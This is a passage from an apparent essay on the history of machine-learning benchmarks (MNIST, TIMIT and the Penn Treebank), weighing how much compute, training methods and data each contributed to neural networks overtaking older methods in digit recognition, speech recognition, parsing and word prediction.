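| 3.26 million | 0.46% | 44.2 hours | 74 days | 4.0 years |
| 6.69 million | 0.41% | 66.7 hours | 111 days | 6.1 years |
| 12.11 million | 0.35% | 114.5 hours | 191 days | 10.4 years |

The last two columns are rough estimates. The factor of 40 applies to running and adjusting the network, but the card bent images only about ten times faster than the processor. In the group's 2011 experiments, bending took 3% to 10% of the total time. If the share was similar in 2010, the 191 days would fall to between 177 and 187. The factor of 20 is a larger source of error because it comes from a passing remark rather than a measurement. It is also a minimum, so the real figure could be well over ten years.

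However, a researcher in 1998 could have finished sooner by waiting for a faster machine. If processors became 20 times faster at a steady pace between 1998 and 2010, someone who waited four years and then bought a new computer would have finished in about eight years, around 2006. A well-funded laboratory could also have used more than one processor. In the mid-1990s the AT&T group trained a plain network on a parallel supercomputer called MUSIC, though the network had only about 123,000 weights. Cireşan and colleagues considered clusters of computers a poor fit because the machines would lose too much time passing results to one another.

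Stopping training early would also have helped, but not enough to make the large networks competitive. They got below 1% error in under two hours on the graphics card, or about 67 days on a late-1990s processor. LeNet-5 did better than that after two or three days. A researcher with one computer in 1998 could have spent two months training a large plain network and reasonably concluded that it was the worse design.

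Graphics cards also needed software before researchers could use them easily. Until 2007, programmers had to express a calculation as a series of drawing operations. Several groups did this for neural networks from 2005 on, but the early speedups were modest. NVIDIA, which makes the cards, then released CUDA, a general programming language for them, and the record was set within three years.

### Hardware against elastic deformation

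Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", although they expected methods that combined both to prevail. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author, similarly wrote in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that the convolutional networks the group later ran on graphics cards were not a breakthrough in the scientific sense, given the earlier work.

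This is a fair reading for the large plain network, but only because elastic deformation already existed. A later experiment by the same group helps to separate the two contributions. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained seven plain networks with one layer of 800 units on the original digits, then seven more on deformed ones. Deformation reduced the average error from 1.80% to 0.69%, and the 12-million-weight network had an error of 0.35%. Deformation therefore accounts for 111 of the 145 additional digits classified correctly, and size and depth for 34. Counting digits slightly understates the contribution of hardware, because the first improvement always corrects the easier mistakes. In proportion, deformation removed 62% of the errors and the larger network removed 49% of the rest.

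The two gains also depended on each other. The group reports that deformation was essential to keep networks of this size from overfitting, so a faster card alone would mainly have let the network memorize 60,000 digits sooner. But most people could not have run 1,400 passes through freshly deformed images without the card. Unfortunately, neither paper gives a score for the largest network on undeformed images, which would show how much of the second gain hardware could have produced alone.

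It is harder to say whether elastic deformation could have come sooner. The AT&T group, which included Simard, was already distorting digits in the mid-1990s. Bending all 60,000 images took 93 seconds on a 2010 processor, which suggests about half an hour on one 20 times slower. Doing this for each of LeNet-5's 20 passes would have added about ten hours to two to three days of training. Elastic deformation would therefore have been feasible in 1998, and what was missing seems to have been the method rather than the compute. But Simard and colleagues trained for hundreds of passes, on hardware they estimated to be about 30 times faster than in the earlier experiments, and bending may help less when a network sees each digit only 20 times.

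One can also call the idea a remedy for missing data. MNIST would then be an odd case of data gating, because more real digits were available and the shortage came partly from the benchmark's rules. The training set is a subset of NIST's collection, and the AT&T group prepared another 50,000 test digits that it never distributed and eventually lost.

The convolutional network of 2003 is the stronger objection to putting hardware first. Based on the layer sizes that Simard and colleagues give, it had roughly 130,000 weights, about a ninetieth as many as the plain network of 2010, yet it misread only five more digits. Sharing filters across the image had made up for the difference in size. A lack of compute therefore held back large plain networks much more than it held back digit recognition. Once the 2010 group ran convolutional networks on graphics cards too, they passed the plain ones again.

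### What a nearly solved benchmark can hide

When the record error rate was 0.39%, only 39 test digits were left to improve on, and some of those have broken strokes or wrong labels. People misread about 0.2% of the digits. Cireşan's network beat the record by four digits. Yadav and Bottou judge such a difference by counting only the digits that one system misreads and the other does not. By their formula, a four-digit lead passes the usual 95% test only if the new network also gets right every digit that the old one got right. A reader of the results table in 2010 had little reason to think that anything important had happened.

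Yadav and Bottou also reconstructed the 50,000 lost test digits, which nobody could have tuned a system to. Error rates were generally somewhat higher on these digits. The rate rose from 0.82% to 1.08% for a network close to LeNet-5, and from 0.24% to 0.32% for the best committee they tried. As in the similar ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test described earlier, the ranking of systems hardly changed, but small differences between the published percentages are hard to trust.

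MNIST obscured the strength of convolutional networks in 1998, when LeNet-5 and the best support vector machine tied at 0.8% error. LeCun and colleagues warned that the benchmark did not show the importance of coping with noise and distortion, because its digits are already cut out, scaled and centered. A program that reads real checks has to deal with stray marks and badly separated characters. By 2007, even nearest neighbor had reached 0.52% error with a similarity measure that allowed for bending in the digits.

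*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) used the same general approach on several datasets, and the number of errors it removed depended heavily on the benchmark. On MNIST, the committee of 35 networks cut the error from the single plain network's 0.35% to 0.23%, a reduction of 34%. The error fell from 10.01% to 6.5% on handwritten Chinese characters, a reduction of 35%, and from 18.5% to 11.21% on the photographs of CIFAR-10, a reduction of 39%. The proportions are nearly the same, but the gain amounts to 12 digits on MNIST, 729 photographs on CIFAR-10 and about 8,200 Chinese characters.

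## TIMIT: recorded speech

TIMIT consists of about five hours of English sentences read aloud, with a label for every speech sound. *Phoneme Recognition from the TIMIT Database Using Recurrent Error Propagation Networks* (Robinson and Fallside, 1990) described a neural network trained on it 15 months after the prototype disc, and *recnet-1.0* (Robinson, 1993) offered a complete recognizer over the internet. But most speech researchers kept using another method until a 2009 result made them reconsider. The lag is therefore 21 years from the prototype, or 19 from the full release in 1990.

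### Making the recordings

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for TIMIT, which is named after Texas Instruments (TI) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993) reports that TI recorded the speech, MIT labeled it, the research institute SRI International helped choose the sentences, and NIST checked the result and put it on disc. A 1986 planning paper gives three reasons for the project: scientists needed examples of how each sound varies, recognizers needed training material, and the field needed a common test.

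The 630 speakers, most of them TI employees, had grown up in different parts of the United States. Each sat in a sound booth near Dallas and read ten sentences. Everyone read the same two sentences that bring out regional accents, one of which was "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". The designers chose the other 2,340 sentences in the dataset to cover as many combinations of sounds as possible.

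In early 1986, MIT was labeling about 100 sentences a week, a rate at which all 6,300 recordings would take 63 weeks. TI originally planned five phases with about 25 hours of speech in total, and the TIMIT disc corresponds to the first phase.

Most researchers divide the data the same way. They train on 462 speakers and leave out the two sentences that everyone read, which gives 3,696 recordings, or a little over three hours. The core test set has 192 recordings of 24 other people reading sentences that do not occur in the training set. A development set of 50 more speakers is used for tuning.

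### Phone error rate

A phone is a single speech sound, such as the "sh" in "she". TIMIT's labels distinguish 61 phones, including several kinds of short silence, like the one just before the burst of a "d" or a "k". For scoring, researchers merge these into 39 categories, using a table reprinted in *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (Fernández, Graves and Schmidhuber, 2008). Mistaking one kind of silence for another therefore doesn't count as an error.

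In one woman's recording, the words "dark suit" come to nine phones after merging, where "sil" is a silence, "aa" the vowel of "dark" and "uw" the vowel of "suit". She closed her mouth for the final "t" but never released it. Suppose a recognizer produces the second row:

| Correct | sil | d | aa | r | sil | k | s | uw | sil | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer | sil | d | aa | | sil | k | s | ih | sil | t |

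It has left out the "r" (a deletion), got the vowel in "suit" wrong (a substitution) and added a "t" (an insertion). The phone error rate is the total number of errors divided by the number of phones in the correct version, here 3/9, or 33%. Scoring uses the alignment with the fewest errors.

### Hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures

The standard method treats speech as a series of states that the program cannot observe directly. A typical system for TIMIT works as follows.

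1. It cuts the recording into overlapping windows, or frames, 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart. It reduces each frame to 39 numbers that describe the mix of frequencies and how that mix is changing.
2. It gives each phone three states, for its beginning, middle and end, so 61 phones have 183 states.
3. For each state, a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, gives the probability of those 39 numbers if the speaker is in that state.
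4. Other tables give the probability of staying in a state or moving on, and of one phone following another.
5. A search multiplies the probabilities along the possible paths and picks the most probable one. The phones on that path are the answer.

Training alternates between estimating which frames belong to which state and refitting the bell curves to those frames.

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, use a sphere to explain the weakness of the third step, which relies on Gaussian mixtures. A few numbers describe a sphere, but covering its surface with Gaussians takes a great many of them. They suspect that speech is similar, because a small number of vocal tract movements produce it. Gaussian mixtures also gain little from using several frames together, since neighboring frames are strongly correlated.

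A neural network can replace the third step without changing the others. It receives a frame with its neighbors and outputs a probability for each state. The search needs the probability of the sound given the state, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the network's output divided by how common the state is. If the network gives silence and "aa" a probability of 0.2 each, and silence is ten times as common in the training set, the sound is ten times as probable given "aa" as given silence.

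### Scores on the core test set

Hinton and colleagues list most of the earlier results in the following table. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network is a recurrent network with memory cells that can hold information over many frames.

| Year | System | Phone error rate | Difference in setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Recurrent network | 26.1% | |
| By 2003 | Committee of classifiers | 24.4% | Several systems combined |
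| 2008 | Small LSTM network | 24.6% | Average of ten runs |
| 2009 | Deep belief network | 23.0% | Best of several designs |
| 2012 | Deep belief network | 20.7% | Less processed input |
| 2013 | Deep LSTM network | 17.7% | Less processed input, one run |
| 2018 | LSTM network | 15.6% | Input adapted to each speaker, average of ten runs |
| 2018 | Committee of LSTM networks | 14.8% | Input adapted to each speaker, average of ten runs |
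| 2020 | wav2vec 2.0 | 8.3% | More data: pre-trained on 960 hours of other recordings |

Between 1994 and 2018 the error rate fell by 43% without any additional recordings. Part of the improvement came from changes in how researchers prepared the input. The usual 39 numbers suit Gaussian mixtures but discard much of the sound. Deep belief networks did better with a plainer description of the frequencies, which kept more of the information that had always been on the disc and lowered their best error rate from 22.4% to 20.7%.

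Facebook first trained wav2vec 2.0 on unlabeled audiobooks, with about 300 times as much audio as TIMIT's training set, and then on TIMIT's labeled speech. TIMIT's three hours of training speech alone were enough for an error of about 15%, but adding more speech reduced it a great deal.

For the network behind the 2008 result, at least, the limit had been the lack of a method, not of computing power. Fernández and colleagues matched the best systems of the time with a single LSTM network of 183,080 weights. Training took about 112 passes through a set of roughly 1.1 million frames. At six operations per weight and frame, that is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. A 200 MHz processor like the one that trained LeNet-5 would have needed at least eight days, assuming one operation per clock cycle, and perhaps a few months in practice. A laboratory willing to wait could have done this in the late 1990s.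 LSTM networks date from 1997, but the training procedure, which learns from a list of phones without knowing when each one starts, came only in 2006.

Five years later, Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, stacked LSTM layers. Going from one layer to five lowered the error from 23.9% to 18.4%. The deeper networks were also larger, but size does not explain the gain, since a single wide layer with 3.8 million weights had an error of 23.0%, while three narrower layers with the same total had 18.6%. Their record of 17.7% came from a design that combined two networks already trained on TIMIT's own sentences and labels.

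### Layer-by-layer pre-training

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton presented the 2009 system in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*. Its network was plain and deep, like the ones Cireşan's group soon trained on MNIST, but its starting weights came from pre-training, whereas theirs were random.

1. The input is a group of 11 neighboring frames, or 429 numbers. Each of the 2,048 units in the first layer switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the weighted sum of its inputs.
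2. The program runs the same weights backward to reconstruct the input from the pattern of units, and then runs the reconstruction forward again.
3. It compares how strongly each input and each unit are active together in the real data and in the reconstruction, and changes the weight between them in proportion to the difference.
4. After many passes it freezes the layer and uses the layer's outputs as the data for training the next one in the same way.
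5. When all the layers are ready, it adds an output for each of the 183 states and trains the whole network with labels and backpropagation.

The rule for changing a weight is Δw = ε(⟨vh⟩data − ⟨vh⟩reconstruction), where v is the input, h is the unit, the angle brackets stand for averages and ε is a small constant. Suppose an on-or-off input and a unit are both on in 60% of the real examples but only 45% of the reconstructions. If ε is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, which makes the pair more likely to come on together. The network learns which patterns are common in speech one layer at a time, and uses labels only at the last stage.

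A second layer reduced the error considerably, but from the fourth layer on it stayed between 23% and 24%. The width of the layers hardly mattered. Four layers of 1,024, 2,048 or 3,072 units all gave an error of about 23.4% or 23.5%. The 23.0% record came from adding a narrow layer of 128 units near the output. It was the lowest test score among several designs. The design in the paper's tables that did best on the development set had a test error of 23.5%, which would still have beaten the old record of 24.4%.

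On one graphics processor, each pass through the training set took the largest network about 5 minutes in pre-training and 13 minutes in backpropagation. In a later project, Dahl measured a speedup of about 30 from such a card. If that ratio applies here, a backpropagation pass would have taken 6.5 hours on an ordinary processor of the time. It would have taken more than five days on a late-1990s processor, which was 20 times slower by the estimate used for the MNIST experiments, and training requires many passes.

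Pre-training contributed less than its reputation suggests. In the comparison by Hinton and colleagues, a six-layer network had an error of 22.4% with pre-training and 23.4% without it. A deep network that started from random weights would therefore also have broken the old record. At about the same time, another group used training techniques from larger speech tasks to reduce the error of Gaussian mixtures on TIMIT to 21.7%, so TIMIT alone gave little reason to abandon them.

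### Larger vocabularies

Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) recall in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications* that the network was only slightly better than the best earlier single system, but that the two made very different mistakes, which persuaded researchers at Microsoft that networks were worth pursuing.

Dahl, Yu and colleagues, in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, then tried the method on spoken searches from Microsoft's Bing service, which included street noise, music and sloppy pronunciation. They made one important change, which was to have the network predict 761 states that also depended on the phones before and after, instead of the states of isolated phones. After training on 24 hours of speech, the network got 69.6% of the test sentences completely right, compared with 63.8%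 for the best Gaussian mixture system. Training took about four days on a graphics card and would have taken about four months without one.

Hinton and colleagues collected the results of five such projects at Microsoft, Google and IBM. The figures are word error rates, except in the Bing row, where they are sentence error rates.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Neural network | Gaussian mixtures, same data | Gaussian mixtures, more data |
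|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3% | | 16.0% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | |

On Switchboard, the network cut errors by a third, which is much better evidence for changing methods than a gain of a point or two on TIMIT. But TIMIT had made the larger projects possible because, like CIFAR-10, it was small enough for researchers to try many designs. The networks that worked best on it became the starting point for tasks on which each experiment took days.

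### Ideas in place of data, and data in place of ideas

By 2013, Deng and colleagues had concluded that layer-by-layer pre-training is unnecessary when labeled data is very plentiful. Backpropagation can then start from random weights, as long as their scale keeps the first corrections from being very large or very small. With that much labeled data, pre-training had mainly served to set this scale, which simpler methods can also do.

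On Switchboard, whose training set is about 100 times the size of TIMIT's, pre-training lowered the word error rate by less than a point, and by even less in networks with five or more layers. The difference from the one-point gain on TIMIT is small. An experiment on the Bing searches shows the benefit of labels more clearly. Adding another 24 hours of speech only to pre-training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 69.8%, while adding the same amount with labels raised it to 71.7%.

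Pre-training thus partly made up for missing labels, and more labels could replace it. The Switchboard results show the same trade-off between method and data on a larger scale. The network trained on 309 hours of speech did as well as Gaussian mixtures trained on 2,000 hours, about six and a half times as much, even though the Gaussian mixtures also adapted to each speaker and combined several systems.

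The amount of data needed to match a better method varies widely, however. On the Bing task, a Gaussian mixture system trained on 2,100 hours of speech got 62.9% of sentences right, only 2.5 points more than a similar system trained on 24 hours and still well below the network's 69.6%. This comparison slightly understates the value of more data, because about a tenth of the extra transcripts were wrong, but probably no affordable number of recordings would have closed the gap.

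Other techniques eventually replaced pre-training even where labels were scarce. *A Survey of Recent DNN Architectures on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task* (Michálek and Vaněk, 2018) compared plain networks trained on the same three hours of TIMIT. One with pre-training and the old S-shaped function averaged 17.0% error, while the best without pre-training averaged 16.9%, using dropout and the simpler function that AlexNet had used. LSTM networks did better than either, and *Recurrent DNNs and its Ensembles on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task* (Vaněk, Michálek and Psutka, 2018) lowered the error to 14.8% by averaging several of them.

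### Why the earlier neural networks lost

Speech researchers had used neural networks in place of Gaussian mixtures since the late 1980s, usually with a single layer between input and output. According to Hinton and colleagues, these networks did not outperform Gaussian mixtures by enough to displace them, and neither the hardware nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and a lot of data. Gaussian mixtures were also more practical because a laboratory could spread their training over many ordinary computers. Neural networks remained in use mainly as a source of extra inputs for the Gaussian mixtures.

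Researchers also set aside some promising designs. Deng and colleagues say that recurrent networks like Robinson's went out of favor because they were hard to train. Convolutional networks had shown early promise, but researchers applied their filters across time, where the hidden Markov model already handled most of the variation. Researchers needed no new recordings to discover that the filters were much more useful across frequencies, because people with longer or shorter vocal tracts produce the same sounds at slightly different pitches.

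The two reviews are recollections by people who helped bring neural networks back, and they differ in emphasis. The 2013 review credits deeper networks, sensible starting weights together with faster hardware, and the larger set of context-dependent states. The 2012 review attributes most of the gain to those states and to the use of neighboring frames. The Switchboard experiments suggest that depth mattered at least as much as the frames. All the systems compared used context-dependent states. A one-layer network given a single frame got 29.4% of words wrong, worse than Gaussian mixtures at 27.4%. Giving it 11 frames reduced this to 25.7%, and arranging about the same number of weights in seven layers, with pre-training, reduced it to 19.6%.

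Beating Gaussian mixtures on the Bing searches did not require a deep network, though. Dahl and colleagues also trained a network with one layer of 2,048 units and no pre-training. It was much like those of the early 1990s, except that it predicted context-dependent states, which other researchers had introduced for conventional systems in 1993. It got 68.0% of the development sentences right, compared with 65.5% for the best Gaussian mixture system. By the same arithmetic as for the LSTM network, training it would have taken a 200 MHz processor at least three months, which was slow but feasible for a well-equipped laboratory in the late 1990s.

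## The Penn Treebank: parsing and word prediction

The Penn Treebank is a collection of English text in which annotators have marked the grammar of each sentence. Most research uses its million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Researchers have used this text to measure progress on two tasks, parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) and predicting the next word. Statistical parsers, which counted patterns in the annotated sentences, were learning from it within a few years of its release in 1993. Neural networks took a lasting lead in word prediction only around 2010 and in parsing only in 2014, about 17 and 21 years after the release.

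### What the annotators marked

*Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) describes the first phase of the project. A program labeled every word with one of 36 parts of speech, and annotators corrected its mistakes. In an early trial, correcting the labels took 20 minutes per 1,000 words, while labeling from scratch took 44 minutes and led to more disagreement among the annotators.

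A second program then grouped the words into phrases. It left a phrase unattached if it could not determine the phrase's place from grammar alone, and the annotators attached these phrases with a mouse. In one sample sentence, which mentions "a boatload of samurai warriors blown ashore 375 years ago", "blown ashore" could describe either the boatload or the warriors. The annotators had a notation for recording both readings in such cases.

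After three or four months of practice, the annotators got through between 750 and well over 1,000 words an hour. At the slower rate, one pass through the newspaper text takes about 1,400 hours, less than a working year for one person.

According to its catalog entry, the newspaper text in *Treebank-3* (Marcus, Santorini and colleagues, 1999) comes from 2,499 stories selected from a collection of 98,732. In 2022, this version was still among the ten most distributed collections of its publisher, the Linguistic Data Consortium (2022). Nearly all parsing researchers train on the same 40,000 or so sentences and test on the same 2,416.

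### Scoring a parser with F1

A parser's output can be written as a list of phrases, each with a type, a first word and a last word. The correct tree for "Investors bought shares with voting rights" has seven phrases: the whole sentence, "investors", "bought shares with voting rights", "shares with voting rights", "shares", "with voting rights" and "voting rights". If a parser attaches "with voting rights" to "bought", as though the investors had used those rights to pay, its tree lacks "shares with voting rights" but has the other six phrases.

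Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, here 6/6, or 100%. Recall is the share of the correct phrases that the parser found, here 6/7, or 85.7%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 92.3%

A parser can therefore get the meaning of a sentence badly wrong and still score 92. A gap of one or two points between parsers may represent many misread sentences.

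### Parsers that counted

The leading parsers of the 1990s estimated probabilities from the Treebank's trees. They counted, for example, how often a verb phrase consists of a verb, a noun phrase and a phrase like "with voting rights". They multiplied the probabilities of all the choices in a tree to get the tree's probability, and output the most probable tree.

In *Head-Driven Statistical Models for NL Parsing*, Collins found 12,409 different rules for building phrases in the training sentences, more than half of which occurred only once. He estimated that about one new sentence in seven needs a rule that isn't in the training set. His parser therefore broke each rule into smaller choices, starting with the main word of a phrase and adding its neighbors one at a time.

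It also took distance into account. In "John was believed to have been shot by Bill", the phrase "by Bill" could attach to either "believed" or "shot". In the training set, a phrase of this type comes directly after its verb 15.8% of the time, but is separated from it by another verb only 1.73% of the time. The counts favor the reading in which Bill did the shooting by about nine to one.

These parsers improved quickly. *A Maximum-Entropy-Inspired Parser* reports an average of precision and recall of 86.7% for Charniak's 1997 parser, 88.2% for Collins's 1999 parser and 89.5% for Charniak's new parser in 2000. The most valuable single change, predicting the part of speech of a phrase's main word before the word itself, added nearly two points and required no new data. The 1997 parser had also learned from 30 million words of text that it had parsed itself, but the new parser didn't use this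 text.

Henderson's *Inducing History Representations for Broad Coverage Statistical Parsing* described a neural network parser in 2003 with an F1 of 89.1, only 0.6 below the best parser of the day. But its design, like those of other early neural parsers, depended on a lot of linguistic knowledge, and parsers based on counts remained the standard.

### Attention and machine-parsed sentences

*Grammar as a Foreign Language* (Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014) dropped the specialized design and treated parsing as translation. It represented each tree as a string, so "Investors bought shares" becomes roughly (S (NP XX) (VP XX (NP XX))), where each XX stands for a word. One LSTM, the recurrent network with memory cells that had done well on TIMIT, reads the sentence, and a second LSTM writes the string one symbol at a time.

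In the plain version, the second network starts from the final state of the first, so everything about the sentence has to fit into one fixed set of numbers, a restriction that attention removes.

1. The first network keeps the 256 numbers it computed at each word, instead of passing on only the last ones.
2. Before each output symbol, a small calculation gives every word a score, based on that word's numbers and the current state of the second network.
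3. An exponential formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of word *i* is exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ), where u is the score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The second network receives the average of the words' numbers, using these weights, and produces its next symbol.

The network learned during training where to put the weight. It put almost all the weight on one word at a time, moving through the sentence from left to right as it built the tree.

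| System | Training sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 40,000 from the Treebank | Below 70 |
| LSTM with attention | 40,000 from the Treebank | 88.3 |
| Five LSTMs with attention, combined | 40,000 from the Treebank | 90.5 |
| LSTM without attention | 7 million machine-parsed, 90,000 hand-parsed | 90.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 11 million machine-parsed, 90,000 hand-parsed | 92.5 |
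| BerkeleyParser (2006), based on counts | 40,000 from the Treebank | 90.4 |
| Best earlier combination of parsers (2010) | Treebank and unlabeled text | 92.4 |

On the Treebank's own sentences, attention raised the score by more than 18 points. Without attention, the network needed about 175 times as many sentences to get a comparable gain. In this experiment, attention could therefore substitute for a very large amount of data, and vice versa. With millions of sentences, attention added only about two points, and some of that probably came from a cleaner training set, since two different parsers had agreed on the 11 million sentences.

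Vinyals and colleagues made the extra sentences by taking ordinary news text from the web and parsing it with the BerkeleyParser, which had itself learned from hand-parsed sentences. Apart from its 90,000 hand-parsed sentences, the big training set contained no new human judgments. It mostly reproduced, in millions of examples, what an older method had already extracted from the Treebank. Producing it by hand would have been impractical, because its 11 million sentences contain about 250 million words, which would have taken 333,000 hours to parse at 750 words an hour.

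A smaller set of the same kind had been available since 2000, when Charniak, Blaheta and colleagues published *BLLIP 1987-89 WSJ Corpus Release 1*, about 30 million words of *Wall Street Journal* text that their programs had parsed. No result shows whether this much text would have been enough for an LSTM without attention, but a shortage of machine-parsed text does not explain why nobody tried much earlier.

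Trained on the 40,000 sentences alone, the single network with attention still scored lower than Charniak's parser of 2000. It overtook the older parsers only when trained with the machine-parsed text. Vinyals and colleagues point out that standard parsers were so slow that they would have been hard to train on hundreds of millions of words. The new method's advantage was partly that it could use more data.

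Two other aids mattered less. Dropout, which randomly switches off units, added about two points on the small training set. The researchers also started each word with a word vector, a set of numbers learned from 10 billion words of unlabeled text. These vectors added only 0.3 points on the small set and 0.4 on the large one, so the 88.3 in the table includes a small gain from text outside the treebank.

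The record did not carry over to other kinds of writing. On web text, the best single network scored 84.6, slightly below the 84.8 of a BerkeleyParser trained on a large set.

### Word representations that depend on the sentence

Outside text became more useful once researchers found a better way to learn from it. An older word vector is the same wherever the word occurs, so "bank" has one set of numbers for both rivers and money. ELMo, a technique from 2018, trains a language model on a large amount of unlabeled text, then runs the model over a sentence to produce numbers for each word that reflect the words around it.

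*Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (Kitaev and Klein, 2018) tested a parser with and without these representations. Trained on the Treebank alone, the parser had a recall of 93.20% and a precision of 93.90%, for an F1 of 93.55. ELMo raised the F1 to 95.13, closing about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 100. This gain was about five times the gain from word vectors in 2014, although the later parser had less room to improve.

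The score of 93.55 shows how much a parser could still learn from the Treebank's sentences a quarter of a century after their release. It falls short of 100% by less than half as much as Charniak's 1997 parser did, even though that parser used 30 million extra words. Some of the gain came from replacing the LSTM that processes the sentence with layers of attention. Another half a point on the development sentences came from keeping information about a word's identity separate from information about its position. Training took 18 hours on one graphics card, so a large computer was not essential by then.

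### Perplexity

For word prediction, researchers ignore the grammar and use the Treebank as plain text. They train on 930,000 words and test on 82,000, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and one symbol for everything else. The model gives a probability to each word of the test text, based on the words before it. Perplexity is the typical value of one divided by that probability:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_K)^(1/K)

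Suppose a model gives the words of a three-word test the probabilities 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The inverses of these probabilities multiply to 10 × 100 × 1,000 = 1,000,000, and the cube root of that product, 100, is the model's perplexity. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a probability of 0.01 for the last word would have reduced it to about 46.

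The traditional method is the n-gram model, which counts how often each word followed the few words before it. When a sequence of five words never occurred in training, the model falls back on shorter sequences. *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* (Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues, 2011) collected results from many groups on the same words. The best n-gram model had a perplexity of 141.2.

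The older neural networks, which used only a fixed number of preceding words, did no better, at 140.2 and 141.8. Ahmad Emami's network, which also used grammatical information, had reached 131.3 and held the record for a time. Mikolov's recurrent network reached 124.7, a modest lead over the 125.7 of the n-gram model with a cache, which raises the probability of words that have occurred recently.

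Combining models made a larger difference. Mikolov and colleagues reached a perplexity of 79.4 by averaging the predictions of many recurrent networks, several other models and the n-gram counts, and by letting some of the networks keep learning as they processed the test text.

### Dropout and larger networks

Making the networks larger did not help at first. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM network with 54 million weights on the Treebank, or 58 weights for every training word. He also trained a smaller one that predicted single characters. Both were "easily able to overfit the training data". The larger network had a perplexity of 138, little better than models based on word counts, and adding random noise to its weights reduced this to 126. A network he trained on a much larger sample of Wikipedia underfit instead.

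Dropout was the obvious remedy for overfitting, but it had worked poorly in recurrent networks. An LSTM's memory cell shows why. At each word, the cell updates its content by the rule

new content = f × old content + i × new information

where f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh each time. With f at 0.95 and i at 0.1, an old value of 0.8 and new information of −0.5 give 0.76 − 0.05 = 0.71. An f close to 1 preserves the content over many words. If dropout interferes with this path at every word, half the time, a value has about one chance in 1,000 of surviving ten words untouched.

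In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) applied dropout only to the connections from one layer to the next, not to those from one word to the next. In a two-layer network, information then passes through dropout three times, no matter how long ago it entered. Another group had found the same method independently in 2013, soon after dropout came into use, so it was probably not hard to find.

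Their best network without dropout had only 200 units per layer, because larger ones overfit, but dropout let them use up to 1,500. The weight counts and processor times below are calculated from the layer sizes and the number of training passes, under the same assumptions as the estimate for the LSTM network on TIMIT, including a 200 MHz processor.

| Network | Weights | Perplexity | Graphics card | Late-1990s processor, at least |
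|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no dropout | 4.6 million | 114.5 | 2–3 hours | 11 days |
| Ten small ones averaged, no dropout | 46 million | 80.0 | 20–30 hours | 110 days |
| Medium, with dropout | 20 million | 82.7 | Half a day | 5.5 months |
| Large, with dropout | 66 million | 78.4 | 1 day | 2.5 years |

The large network alone did slightly better than the collection of models from 2011. Its gain over the small network required both dropout and more compute, much as the gain on MNIST had required both elastic deformation and the graphics card. A network that large would have memorized the 930,000 words without dropout, and one small enough to train without the extra compute would not have needed dropout.

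But averaging ten small networks gave nearly the same result with no dropout and about an eighth of the computation. The ten networks can train on separate machines, so a laboratory with ten ordinary computers could have reached a perplexity of about 80 in the late 1990s after weeks or months of computing. The LSTM dates from 1997, the text was public, and averaging was a familiar technique.

The estimate leaves out know-how that researchers had not yet accumulated. The LSTM networks of 2013 and 2014 differed from the original in small ways, including how they calculated corrections to the weights. They also needed a limit on the size of those corrections, which sometimes became too large without one. Graves admits in a footnote that he had used such a limit in all his earlier LSTM papers and forgotten to mention it. Anyone who tried to repeat that work from the published descriptions would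 have lacked an important step.

### Tuning an old design

After 2014, researchers proposed new designs to replace the LSTM. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested whether they were better. Melis and his colleagues compared the LSTM with the recurrent highway network, a 2016 design, and with a network cell that an automated search had selected from thousands of candidates by its score on the Treebank. They gave each design the same number of weights and used the same automatic method to tune its settings, such as training step size and the amount of dropout.

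| Design | Published perplexity | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Cell from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The published figures are for networks of 24 to 28 million weights, and the tuned networks have 24 million. With tuning, the LSTM, the oldest of the three designs, moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues think it gained most because researchers tend to tune the design they are proposing more thoroughly than the one they are trying to beat. The automatically selected cell did clearly worse than the LSTM on two other collections of text, which suggests the search had partly fitted it to the Treebank.

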